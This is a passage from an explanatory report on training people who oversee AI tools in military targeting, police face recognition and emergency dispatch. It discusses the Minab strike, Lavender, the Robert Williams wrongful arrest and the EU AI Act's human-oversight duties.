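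On current evidence, the most likely explanation is therefore a data failure that several human reviews missed. The Washington Post (2026), also relying on anonymous sources, attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which would be true whether or not AI was involved.

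Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a scan of Iranian business listings found the school. Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. This seems worth trying, but its usefulness would depend on how many false alarms it raised. Reviewers with thousands of targets might start to dismiss its alerts, as Copenhagen's dispatchers seem to have done.

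Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed the software. Keating reports, again citing Bloomberg, that the upgrades are meant to make the system re-review its underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. How much this helps depends on which sources the system checks. If it checked only the official target database, it would find the same wrong label and miss the analyst's 2019 note. Staff who use the new version need to know which sources it covers, or they may rely on the automated review and skip their own.

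Cohen reports that an independent investigation went to Central Command in April, and that only a handful of officers could see what the staff involved had told interviewers. CNN's sources said these accounts could help commanders who were still launching strikes avoid mistakes. Central Command had also not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts study all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that the investigation was intended to replace that stage, and that the delay came from having to examine failures that went back years.

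In May, a US commander defended the slow pace of the inquiry into the Minab strike, saying that the site was an active cruise missile base and that this had made the investigation complex (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). In July, senators asked for a version that the public could read (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Britain published its inquiry into the Tornado shootdown the year after it happened, so trainers could learn exactly what the Patriot crew had seen. Anyone who wants to build an exercise from the Minab strike has to rely on newspaper reports.

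### Lavender and the rules in Gaza

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner *Local Call* published an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham of an Israeli army system called Lavender. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

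One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to Keating's summary of the investigation, staff often acted as a "rubber stamp", despite evidence that the system was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were marked by mistake. Checking a target's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake, because the armed groups' fighters are men, but it would not catch a male civilian and so would miss most of the errors that mattered.

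The army rejected this account. It denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described its information systems as tools that help analysts. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the army's rules.

The army and Abraham's sources disagree about what Lavender's output was for and what analysts did. The army described a database for cross-referencing intelligence, while the sources described what was in practice a list of people to strike. Staff can spend only 20 seconds on an independent examination that the rules require, so the army's statement about its rules does not disprove the officers' account of their work. The accounts of six anonymous officers also do not establish how every unit behaved.

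If the officers were right, better training in how to check a target would have achieved little unless analysts also had more time. Jovchevski and colleagues' definition of automation bias excludes errors made by people with an unreasonable workload. But the workload was partly a choice. Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 people would take about 6,200 hours, or 26 twelve-hour shifts for a team of 20. A larger team could have done it in a week. Ten minutes might still be too short to establish whether somebody belongs to an armed group, but it would allow an analyst to check more than the person's sex.

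Knowledge of the error rate was not obviously missing either. Abraham reported that the army checked a sample of several hundred targets, found that about 90 per cent were correct, and then approved wide use of the list. Analysts taught in a course that the system erred about one time in ten would only have learned of an error rate the army had already accepted.

Later reporting put more weight on the rules for strikes. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of Hamas's attack on Israel, had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on a wider range of targets. Each strike could endanger up to 20 civilians, a much higher limit than in earlier wars. Fewer identification errors would have saved some people, but even when an analyst correctly identified a militant, the order allowed a strike that would kill a family. Only stricter rules could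 have protected people living near such targets.

Different conditions may explain why military personnel in the Israeli experiment described earlier were more reluctant to approve strikes that came from an AI system, while the wartime accounts describe rubber-stamping. An officer who hesitates in a war has commanders waiting for more targets, a pressure that participants in an experiment don't face.

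### Teaching people to build and check targets

Besides V Corps' exercise with Maven, the US Army has run the week-long course for future trainers. What ordinary users learn about the system's weaknesses depends on what those trainers teach them. The ship and Minab cases suggest that the course should cover how to trace a finding to its original source and how to tell when that source was last updated.

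A course on the software also assumes that its users understand targeting. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to fill these jobs. In the mammogram experiment, the radiologists who best resisted wrong AI advice had more than 15 years' experience. A military with few experienced targeting staff may have few people who would notice a new wall and separate entrance at a naval base.

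Shanahan sees a risk that staff will rely too much on machine output and cut short their own review, and told Albergotti that future training would have to find the right balance between humans and machines. But Shanahan also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. That criticism applies more to commanders than to analysts, so an exercise should include the people who set target quotas and deadlines. If only junior analysts attend, they may learn to question an old record and then return to a headquarters where nobody has time to listen to them.

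## Police staff who check face recognition matches

Police, like commanders, act on findings that other people pass on, and some of these findings come from face recognition software. In a photo search, the software compares a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of known faces, such as mugshots or driving licence photos, and returns the most similar ones as a candidate list. A reviewer then decides whether any of them shows the suspect. With live cameras, the software checks the face of each person who passes against a watchlist of wanted people and alerts an operator to likely matches.

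Staff who review photo searches are seldom in a hurry, but they may have only one poor picture of the suspect. Staff who check live matches have to decide before the person walks away, but an officer nearby can stop the person and ask who they are. In both jobs, accepting a wrong match can put an innocent person in a cell, while rejecting a correct one leaves an offender free, and probably nobody will notice the error.

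### How well people review candidate lists

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on a task that Australian passport staff do to catch applicants who already hold a passport under another name. Each participant saw an applicant's photo above eight faces that commercial software had picked from more than a million passport photos. They had 18 seconds to find the applicant or say that none of the faces matched. Half the sets of eight included an older photo of the applicant.

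| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| **Students and members of the public (48 people)** | 47.6 per cent |
| **Passport staff who review lists as part of their job (24)** | 48.1 per cent |
| **Specialist face examiners (7)** | 69.1 per cent |

Someone who rejected every list would have scored 50 per cent, slightly more than the passport staff, who check about 60 lists a day at work. The time limit was probably not the main problem, because 36 students in an earlier experiment did no better without one. The task is hard because the software is good at finding people who look alike, and a larger database contains more lookalikes.

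Long practice did not seem to help, as passport staff who had worked there longer were no more accurate. Individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. The examiners had been at the passport office for about four years on average, half as long as the review staff, although two had more than 15 years' experience elsewhere.

There is little evidence that short training helps either. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photos with people standing in front of them. They accepted 14 per cent of the photos that showed somebody else, and their accuracy was unrelated to experience or training. Nearly all of them had taken a short course on comparing faces feature by feature, so the study had few untrained officers for comparison. On another task, however, the officers did no better than students.

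The examiners' results are more encouraging. They picked a wrong face less often than the other groups and found the right one more often when it was on the list. But they were just as likely as the others to say that an applicant was not on the list when the older photo was there. The cause of their better results is unclear, because examiners had more training than the review staff, worked alongside other specialists and may have chosen the job because they were good at it. If police examiners have the same strengths, they will wrongly identify fewer innocent people and find more offenders than other staff.

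Guidelines for training in face comparison have existed since at least 2011. White and colleagues wrote in 2015 that nobody had yet validated them, and that some recommended methods had failed to improve accuracy. In other experiments, accuracy had improved when people were told whether each decision was right, and when they decided in groups. A police unit could do both cheaply, using old cases where it knows whether the faces matched.

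White and colleagues mainly advised testing people and giving the work to those who do well. Two later papers, *Improving face identification with specialist teams* and *Selecting police super-recognisers*, have used candidate-list tests to study how to select such people. Training may still be worthwhile, but a manager who picks a reviewer at random and sends them on a short course could easily end up with someone who is wrong half the time.

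The researchers also suggested planting known matches in the daily work to measure how many of them staff miss. They cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. At that rate, someone who checks 60 lists a day sees at most about one real case every seven working days, so without planted cases it would take years to find out how often that person misses one.

### What the reviewer sees first

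White and colleagues shuffled the eight faces, so participants could not tell which one the software rated most similar. Police reviewers often see the software's ranking. Michigan's system, for example, lists the most similar faces first, with a score below each one. This may lead reviewers to look harder for similarities in the top few faces.

The software's score can still be useful if the reviewer judges the match independently. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018) describes a face-matching test on which researchers achieved perfect accuracy by combining one examiner's responses with those of the best algorithm, although neither was perfect alone. A reviewer who has already seen the score may simply agree with it, which would reduce the value of combining the two.

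A police unit could shuffle the faces and hide their scores until the reviewer has recorded a decision. Schlicker's team found no overall benefit from this kind of independent-first judgement when they tried it on heart sounds, so a unit should test it on its own staff before relying on it.

### The search that led to Robert Williams

In October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Fifteen months later, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for about 30 hours over the theft, which he had nothing to do with. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which helped represent Williams when he sued the city, this was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false face recognition match.

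Jennifer Coulson, a Michigan State Police examiner, ran the search in March 2019 and later described it under oath in ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2024):

1. Detroit police sent three stills from the shop's security video. Coulson chose one and cropped other people out of it.
2. She ran it through three algorithms. Two returned 243 faces each, and the third, which searched an FBI database, returned none.
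3. She compared faces from both lists with the still, feature by feature. A driving licence photo of Williams was ninth on one list, and he was not on the other.
4. She decided that Williams was similar enough to be an "investigative lead", meaning someone for the police to look into further.
5. A second examiner agreed, and the state police sent the lead to Detroit.

The two main algorithms return either 243 faces or none, so a full list does not mean that the culprit is on it. If the culprit is not in the database, every face on the list is wrong. Coulson testified that she usually looks at about the first 25 faces when the picture is clear and up to 150 when it is poor. Checking more faces makes sense because a poor picture may push the right face down the list, but it also means she has to examine more lookalikes when they are harder to tell apart.

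Two warning signs were available. Coulson knew that Williams was missing from the second list but did not act on this. The licence photo had also expired, and according to Williams's lawyers, the state had a newer photo of him that did not come up as a likely match. Coulson did not check whether the licence was current, and no protocol required her to check whether other photos of the same person matched.

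When a lawyer asked which similarities had persuaded her, Coulson listed the nose, ears, lips, cheeks and facial hair, among other features. The question was about similarities, so her answer does not show whether she gave enough weight to differences. But lookalikes share many features, so courses should teach reviewers to look for one clear difference that would rule a person out.

The second examiner received only the lead report, not the candidate lists, so could not see that the software had ranked eight other people above Williams. Agreeing that two photos look alike is much easier than deciding that nobody else on the list looks more like the suspect.

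### Who could have stopped the arrest

The search was the first of several steps. The table compares what happened with the rules Detroit accepted in 2024, when it settled the lawsuit without admitting liability. The account of the search comes from Coulson's testimony, and the rest comes mostly from the allegations by Williams's lawyers in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023). The rules are in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024).

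| Who could have stopped it | What reportedly happened | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| **Detective who requested the search** | Sent a dark, blurred still in which a cap partly hid the face | Only trained staff can request a search, and only for serious violent crimes or home invasions |
| **Examiner** | Chose Williams from ninth place on one list | Detroit's examiners must reject unsuitable pictures and report flaws in the ones they use |
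| **Second examiner** | Agreed after seeing only the lead report | Another examiner and a supervisor must both sign off the lead |
| **Detective who took over the case** | Held a photo line-up with a security consultant who had only watched the video | Only eyewitnesses can take part, and a supervisor must first confirm that there is independent evidence |
| **Supervisor** | Approved the warrant request despite having no experience of investigations | Two commanders must approve an arrest or warrant request in writing |
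| **Prosecutor and magistrate** | Approved the warrant without seeing the video or learning that the consultant was not an eyewitness | Police must attach the lead report to the warrant request |
| **Police managers** | Banned face searches for non-violent thefts in September 2019, but left the warrant in force | Auditors must review arrests and warrants since 2017 that followed a face search |
| **Officers who questioned Williams** | Realised he was not the thief, but said they had no authority to release him | None |

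The line-up did the most damage because it looked like a second piece of evidence. The consultant had never seen the thief in person. She compared the line-up photos with a still from the video that had produced the match, after a detective had told her that face recognition had found a suspect. Even a genuine eyewitness can pick the wrong person in this situation, because the software has selected someone who resembles the culprit. Williams's lawyer Philip Mayor told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that police had in effect "used a computer to create a rigged lineup".

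The detective had also received a warning, in capital letters on the lead report, that the report was not a positive identification and did not give police grounds for an arrest. He still wrote in the warrant request that the search had produced a "hit". The warning seems to have worked no better than the word "Verify" on the screen in Skitka's experiments, which did little to make people check.

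According to the complaint, the detective had no training in face recognition or even in how to be a detective, so the case does not show that training fails. But some of the missing checks required no knowledge of AI. Nobody established where Williams was at the time of the theft. He was driving home from work outside Detroit. The detective tried to arrange a line-up with shop staff, one of whom had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but the company did not want to make its employees appear in court. He could then have left the case unsolved.

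### What Detroit's staff now have to learn

Detroit paid Williams $300,000, as Ed White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. It also agreed to a training programme, which a court can enforce until June 2028. Detectives and their supervisors in units that use face recognition have to learn:

- that a lead is not an identification
- how the software searches, which photos it searches and how an examiner then compares faces
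- how lighting, camera angle, picture quality and anything covering the face affect accuracy
- that studies have found the technology less accurate for people with darker skin
- how to read the lead report, and what the department's rules require.

Trained examiners teach the course, and the city had a year to give it to all current staff in these units. New detectives cover similar material in detective school. All sworn officers study the rules on face recognition and line-ups in their annual training.

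This training combines AI literacy with instruction on a specific tool, and it covers what the first detective needed to know about poor pictures. But the settlement does not require a minimum number of hours, a test, or practice on wrong matches. A detective could attend the course and still be persuaded by a good lookalike. An instructor could add an exercise in which detectives receive a convincing lead on an innocent person and have to find the evidence that clears that person.

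The rule on evidence matters more than the training course. Police can no longer seek a warrant or make an arrest based only on a face recognition lead, or on a lead plus a line-up. They need other reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone records. This protects a suspect even when the same resemblance has fooled every reviewer. Under these rules, police could not have requested the search for the watch thief.

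An examiner must state how many other photos of the person are in the database and when each was taken, which could lead a detective to ask why a newer one did not match. But the rules do not require the examiner to report where the person ranked in the search results or whether another algorithm left that person out. They also do not specify what the second examiner must see. A second signature, which European rules also require for some face recognition systems, is a much weaker check if the second person sees only the first person's choice.

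Detroit had already introduced a review by a second examiner in April 2019, a month after the search, but did not apply it to earlier leads. The ACLU says that several more false arrests followed in the city. Michigan Public describes the case of a woman named Woodruff, who was visibly pregnant, although the offender was not, a difference any officer could have noticed without training.

### Real-time crime centres

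Detroit's face search forms carry the name of its Real Time Crime Center. American police staff in such centres monitor cameras and other sources of information and pass what they find to officers in the field. Anyone with access to Detroit's face recognition system must pass a background check and complete the "required training". The police department must also log searches, randomly check whether users follow the rules, and report the number of searches and leads to a civilian board every week.

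The settlement describes the detectives' course but does not set a syllabus for the examiners. Coulson, who worked for the state, had taken courses from the FBI and a private company, as well as in-house training, once each. According to the ACLU (2024), exhibits from the deposition of Nathan Howell, who testified for the city, include FBI training in face comparison, so some Detroit examiners may have taken a similar course. One course may be enough to teach the method, but staff would need regular tests to show whether they are still accurate.

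These rules bind only Detroit. In *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*, Perry (2026) lists hiring and training among the things experienced centre leaders think new supervisors should attend to. That suggests individual centres still make many of their own decisions about both. A centre hiring face reviewers could start with a candidate-list test, since White and colleagues found that years in the job are a poor predictor of accuracy.

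### Live cameras in London

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) made 962 arrests using live face recognition between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the software scanned more than three million faces and that the Met put its false alert rate at 0.0003 per cent. The system wrongly flagged ten people, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. Officers did not stop four of them, spoke briefly to the other six, and arrested none.

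The Met usually mounts the cameras on a van, but in a six-month pilot in the borough of Croydon that ended in March 2026, it fixed them to lampposts and similar structures. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that staff monitor these cameras remotely while officers on the ground identify the people flagged. During the pilot, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras, and police made 173 arrests. The Met planned to bring fixed cameras to the West End by the end of 2026.

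This arrangement gives police two chances to catch a false alert. The remote operator can compare the two pictures, and the officer can look at the person and ask for a name. The second check is useful but fallible, since the Australian passport officers also had the person in front of them when they accepted one false photo in seven. Police should also be careful about crediting staff for the four people who were not stopped, because an officer may have lost the person in the crowd rather than spotted the error.

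The false alert rate of 0.0003 per cent is a share of everyone who walks past, but an operator needs to know what share of alerts are wrong. If nearly all the 962 arrests followed a correct alert, the positive predictive value was about 99 per cent, compared with 17.8 per cent for Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts. Copenhagen's dispatchers therefore see mostly false alerts, while the Met's operators see so few that they could easily stop looking for them, and some may never have seen one. The Met's operators need practice with false alerts, ideally in a simulation, so that no officer stops a real person because of a planted error.

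Alerts can be much less reliable elsewhere even when the software's error rate is the same. The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The rate of false alerts per face scanned was almost the same as the Met's, but the stations had no correct alerts. Either hardly anyone on the watchlist passed the cameras, or the cameras missed them. An operator who moved from the Met's cameras to the stations would need to trust alerts much less, even if the software were identical.

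Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met said that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. But whether chance could explain the imbalance depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about one time in 18, and if 30 per cent were, about one time in 600. Until the cause is clear, operators' practice cases should include plenty of Black faces, with both true and false matches.

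The figures also leave out wanted people who passed the cameras without triggering an alert. An operator has little chance of noticing them, because nobody can compare thousands of passers-by with a watchlist from memory. The force could measure how often the system misses people by adding volunteers' photos to a test watchlist and having the volunteers walk past the cameras.

In November 2026, 100 Met officers were trying out handheld face recognition on the street, according to Big Brother Watch (2026). Detroit's rules ban both live and handheld face recognition. If one officer takes the picture, reads the result and decides what to do, there is no remote operator to disagree. The officer would need to learn the reviewer's job as well as their own, and do it while the person waits.

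## Legal and official duties to train staff

A lawsuit settlement requires Detroit's police to teach detectives about face recognition. Few command centres are under such a court order, so general laws and official policies determine what they must teach. The most detailed law is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It places duties on "providers", who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on "deployers", the organisations that use them. A command centre is normally a deployer.

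### What the AI Act requires

Article 4 covers AI literacy for staff who use any AI system, whatever its level of risk. It has applied since February 2025, but the EU weakened it in July 2026. Employers originally had to do their best to ensure that staff had a "sufficient" level of AI literacy. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, they must take measures that support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The measures must take account of what staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect.

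The amended duty no longer includes the word "sufficient". An inspector could once have asked whether call-takers knew enough about their software, but now has to ask mainly whether their employer did something to teach them. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amendments, describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort, which overstates it a little because the original wording also required only best efforts. The EU's lawmakers argued that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms. That argument is reasonable for a shop with a chatbot, but less so for an ambulance service.

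Stricter duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply such a system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override what it recommends
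- stop it safely.

This list is unusually good for a law, and it covers much of what the Patriot crews lacked in 2003. But people who know about automation bias can still be swayed by it, as Skitka's students were when they followed many wrong directives after learning about it. A supplier might argue that a warning in the manual meets this part of Article 14, since the text does not require anyone to show that the warning changes what staff do.

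The command centre must provide trained people. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support. Deployers can decide how to organise this. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. A trainer could use those logs to find real cases for practice, if data protection rules allow it.

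None of these provisions mentions the opposite error of rejecting correct advice. Article 14's requirement to interpret output correctly could cover it, and a dispatcher who dismisses a true cardiac arrest alert endangers someone's health. Still, an ambulance service that taught its staff only to distrust the software could fairly claim to have followed the text.

### Which command centre tools count as high-risk

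artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes software that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances, or sorts emergency patients by urgency. It also covers several police uses. The Commission has published examples for emergency services in the European Commission's *Essential Services* and for police in the European Commission's *Law Enforcement*. Most of the table comes from these, and the entry on face recognition comes from the Act's own list.

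| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Listens to emergency calls and flags signs of a life-threatening condition** | Yes | It helps classify the call |
| **Transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords** | No | It does not judge how serious the call is |
| **Ranks patients in an emergency department by urgency** | Yes | It sets priorities |
| **Shows a commander where casualties are and their body temperature** | Exempt | It arranges facts without ranking the patients |
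| **Estimates healing time to help manage hospital beds** | No | It does not sort emergency patients |
| **Estimates whether a detained person will reoffend** | Yes | It assesses an individual |
| **Predicts where burglaries are likely** | No | It assesses places, not individuals |
| **Detects gunshots or weapons** | No | It detects sounds or objects, not who people are |
| **Identifies people at a distance by comparing faces with a database** | Yes | The Act lists remote biometric identification |

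Copenhagen's cardiac arrest software closely fits the first entry. The Swedish software that chose between waiting patients also seems to count, because it set priorities for sending ambulances. Bradford's command centre and London's police cameras are outside the Act's territory because Britain has left the EU. A bed display like Bradford's in an EU hospital would probably not be high-risk.

The first two tools are similar, since both pick out words from what a panicking caller says. The second, the transcription tool, makes no judgement of its own, but it can still lead to an omission error, because a call-taker may relax if it fails to highlight "not breathing". A false alert from gunshot detection could send armed officers to a street where they expect to meet a gunman, yet the Act gives the staff who check these alerts no right to specific training. Only the weaker duty in Article 4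 covers them.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, sets out the Commission's interpretation of the Act. The guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A centre that bases its training on the guidelines' examples relies on a sensible but slightly uncertain reading of the law.

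AI simulations in which first responders practise for emergencies are one example of systems that are not high-risk under the entry for emergency services. A dispatch centre could therefore use simulated callers to rehearse difficult calls without taking on the duties that apply to a live dispatch system. It should be more careful if the simulator also grades staff, because Annex III separately lists systems that evaluate workers' performance.

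### The delay to 2027, and in some cases 2030

Command centres were due to start meeting the high-risk rules on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that the changes entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, they were made because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

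| Duty | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| **AI literacy (Article 4)** | 2 February 2025 | Already applies, in a weaker form |
| **Oversight duties for Annex III systems, including dispatch and police tools** | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| **Oversight duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices** | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
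| **Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities** | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The amendments did not change the substance of the oversight duties. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, has the same sentence on competence, training, authority and support as before the amendments.

The last row of the table could matter most to existing command centres. A high-risk system already in use when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030. A public ambulance service with dispatch software installed today may therefore have more than three and a half years before the law requires it to have trained overseers. A private company whose system was not intended for public authorities could in principle wait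 much longer. The rule also gives suppliers a reason to delay a major redesign, even one that would make the system's mistakes easier to see.

Staff need the training as soon as they start using the tool, so a centre has little reason to wait. The delay mainly affects centres that would train staff only if the law required it.

Penalties may not persuade command centres to comply either. The Act allows fines for deployers that neglect their oversight duties, but public authorities run many command centres, and each member state decides how far to fine its own authorities.

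### Two people to confirm a match

The Act adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a camera with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks that only confirm somebody is who they claim to be.

EU or national lawmakers can drop the requirement that two people check a match for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. This is a large exception, and it includes policing, where a wrong match can do some of its worst damage by leading to an arrest. One country might require two people to check a match while a neighbouring country lets a single officer do it. Organisations outside these fields, such as transport companies, can never use the exception, even where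 the law allows them to use such a system.

The case for some flexibility is much stronger for live monitoring than for searches of recorded images. An operator watching live cameras has seconds to alert a colleague before a wanted person disappears, and a small force may have only one trained reviewer on a night shift. In the Robert Williams case, police had months to examine the recorded image that led them to him.

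The Act requires the two people to verify the match "separately", which should at least rule out a colleague who signs without looking. But it does not specify whether the second person must see the other candidates, so it might not prevent a second check as weak as the one in the Williams case. It also does not specify whether the second person may know the first person's answer.

Article 26 has further rules for searches of recorded images in criminal investigations. Police who search for a particular suspect must seek authorisation no later than 48 hours after the search, from a judge or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts linked to the crime. This exception would probably cover a search like the one for the watch thief.

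The European rule also bars police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. A police force could argue that a line-up provided the additional evidence this requires. Detroit's rule is stricter, because it bars an arrest based only on a face recognition lead and a line-up.

### Military rules

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a military system is also used for civilian purposes, such as disaster relief, the Act can cover that use. Otherwise, armed forces follow their own policies and whatever their governments have agreed internationally.

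The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, comes closest to Article 14. The more than 50 states that have endorsed it agree to train personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make sound judgements in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. Training the people who approve its use is important because the failures before the Minab strike reportedly involved senior commanders as well as analysts. However, the declaration is not legally binding.

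United Nations talks in Geneva have focused on autonomous weapons, so they barely cover uses such as an analyst asking a chatbot what a ship is carrying. In their 2023 report, government experts agreed that states should, where necessary, give human operators appropriate training and instructions, but this is a recommendation. States then began negotiating a longer text, with a mandate to finish it by the end of 2026.

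The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has more force. It requires the armed services to provide and periodically review training, so that operators and commanders understand how a weapon's autonomous functions work and what limits they have in realistic conditions. This is close to what Hawley's team recommended for Patriot. The directive binds the department's staff, but the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but probably not software that only helps people find or rank targets. If so, a Patriot crew would have a stronger claim to training than the analyst behind the false report about the Chinese ship.

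British policy covers defence AI more broadly. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and makes this part of system design. In 2024 the ministry issued a directive, JSP 936, on putting its principles into practice. These documents govern the ministry's own work and are not Acts of Parliament.

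The Geneva Conventions require states to teach their armed forces the law of war. An officer who has learned this law knows that attackers must take feasible precautions to protect civilians, but may still not know how to check whether AI software is using a ten-year-old record.

### How precise the duties are

| Rule | Does it bind? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Article 4** | Yes | Measures to support AI literacy |
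| **AI Act, Article 26** | Yes, from December 2027 for most of these tools | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| **2023 Political Declaration** | No | Training on capabilities, limits and automation bias |
| **2023 UN experts' report** | No | Appropriate training and instructions for operators |
| **US Directive 3000.09** | Inside the department | Regularly reviewed training on how weapons behave in realistic conditions |
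| **British policy of 2022** | Inside the ministry | Appropriate understanding among relevant people |
| **Detroit settlement** | Yes, until June 2028 | Named topics, taught by trained examiners |

None of these provisions sets a number of hours, a test or a pass mark. Detroit's settlement is the most specific about what the training must cover, perhaps because its drafters knew which mistakes they wanted to prevent. The others use words such as "necessary" and "appropriate", which leave each organisation to decide how much training is enough.

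Some vagueness in these duties is sensible, because a dispatcher whose alerts are mostly false needs different practice from a camera operator whose alerts are almost always right. Requiring a minimum number of hours might also achieve little, since planted errors still misled the Lahore doctors after 20 hours of AI training.

A practical test would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. A regulator could let each centre decide what to teach but require it to record how often its staff follow the AI's wrong advice and reject its right advice in realistic cases. Both figures are necessary because someone who rejects all advice will catch every error. Small services would need help to build such tests, and nobody yet knows what pass mark would be fair.

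Without a standard like this, an employer can easily mistake paperwork for oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to show human oversight often point to an organisational chart. A chart identifies who is responsible but doesn't show whether that person could recognise a bad recommendation.

### Trained people who cannot intervene

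A more basic objection is that a well-trained overseer may have no real chance to act. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch from the EU's data protection supervisor, argues that adding a human to a process does not by itself improve outcomes. It calls oversight meaningful only if the person's involvement improves the system's decisions. The assumptions it considers flawed include that operators have the authority to decide, have suitable ways to override the system, and know what to do.

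It also borrows the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Likewise, a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology's reputation. The Patriot tactical director came close to this position when an Army board wanted a reprimand for a shot the system had fired in automatic mode. A duty to train can make the problem worse, because an employer can point to the operator's training certificate and say the operator should have known better.

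The AI Act partly answers this objection. Article 26 requires authority and support as well as training, so a centre that trains its call-takers but punishes them for overriding the software would not comply. The article does not mention time, though "support" could mean having enough staff to give each case proper attention. An employer could also interpret it as a telephone helpline. TechDispatch explicitly calls for organisations to provide sufficient time for review, which the Israeli officers who checked Lavender's list reportedly lacked.

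Training is still useful, because people with plenty of time and full authority can still miss an error if they do not know what to look for, as did the students who opened the right readings but failed to take them in. But institutions have to change along with their staff. A headquarters could make questioning recommendations part of somebody's job, so that it does not depend on a junior analyst's courage. That person would ask where the information came from, what the system might have missed and what would show the recommendation to be wrong.

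If commanders always hear the formal challenger's objection and then carry on, staff will soon learn that the role is a formality. The challenger needs the power to delay a decision, at least when the delay is short and the possible harm is great. But a delay may also mean that an ambulance arrives late or a missile lands, so a centre has to agree in advance which decisions can wait and for how long.

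## A training programme built from these cases

Existing rules leave most of the syllabus to each command centre. The programme below has seven parts, in the order new staff would take them. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and some parts have much better support than others.

| Part | Case behind it | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Task skill without the AI** | The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice best | Fair evidence that skill helps, none on how best to teach it |
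| **2. The tool's measured strengths and failures** | Swedish dispatchers overrode high-confidence advice about as often as low-confidence advice | Indirect, because no trial compared staff who knew the figures with staff who did not |
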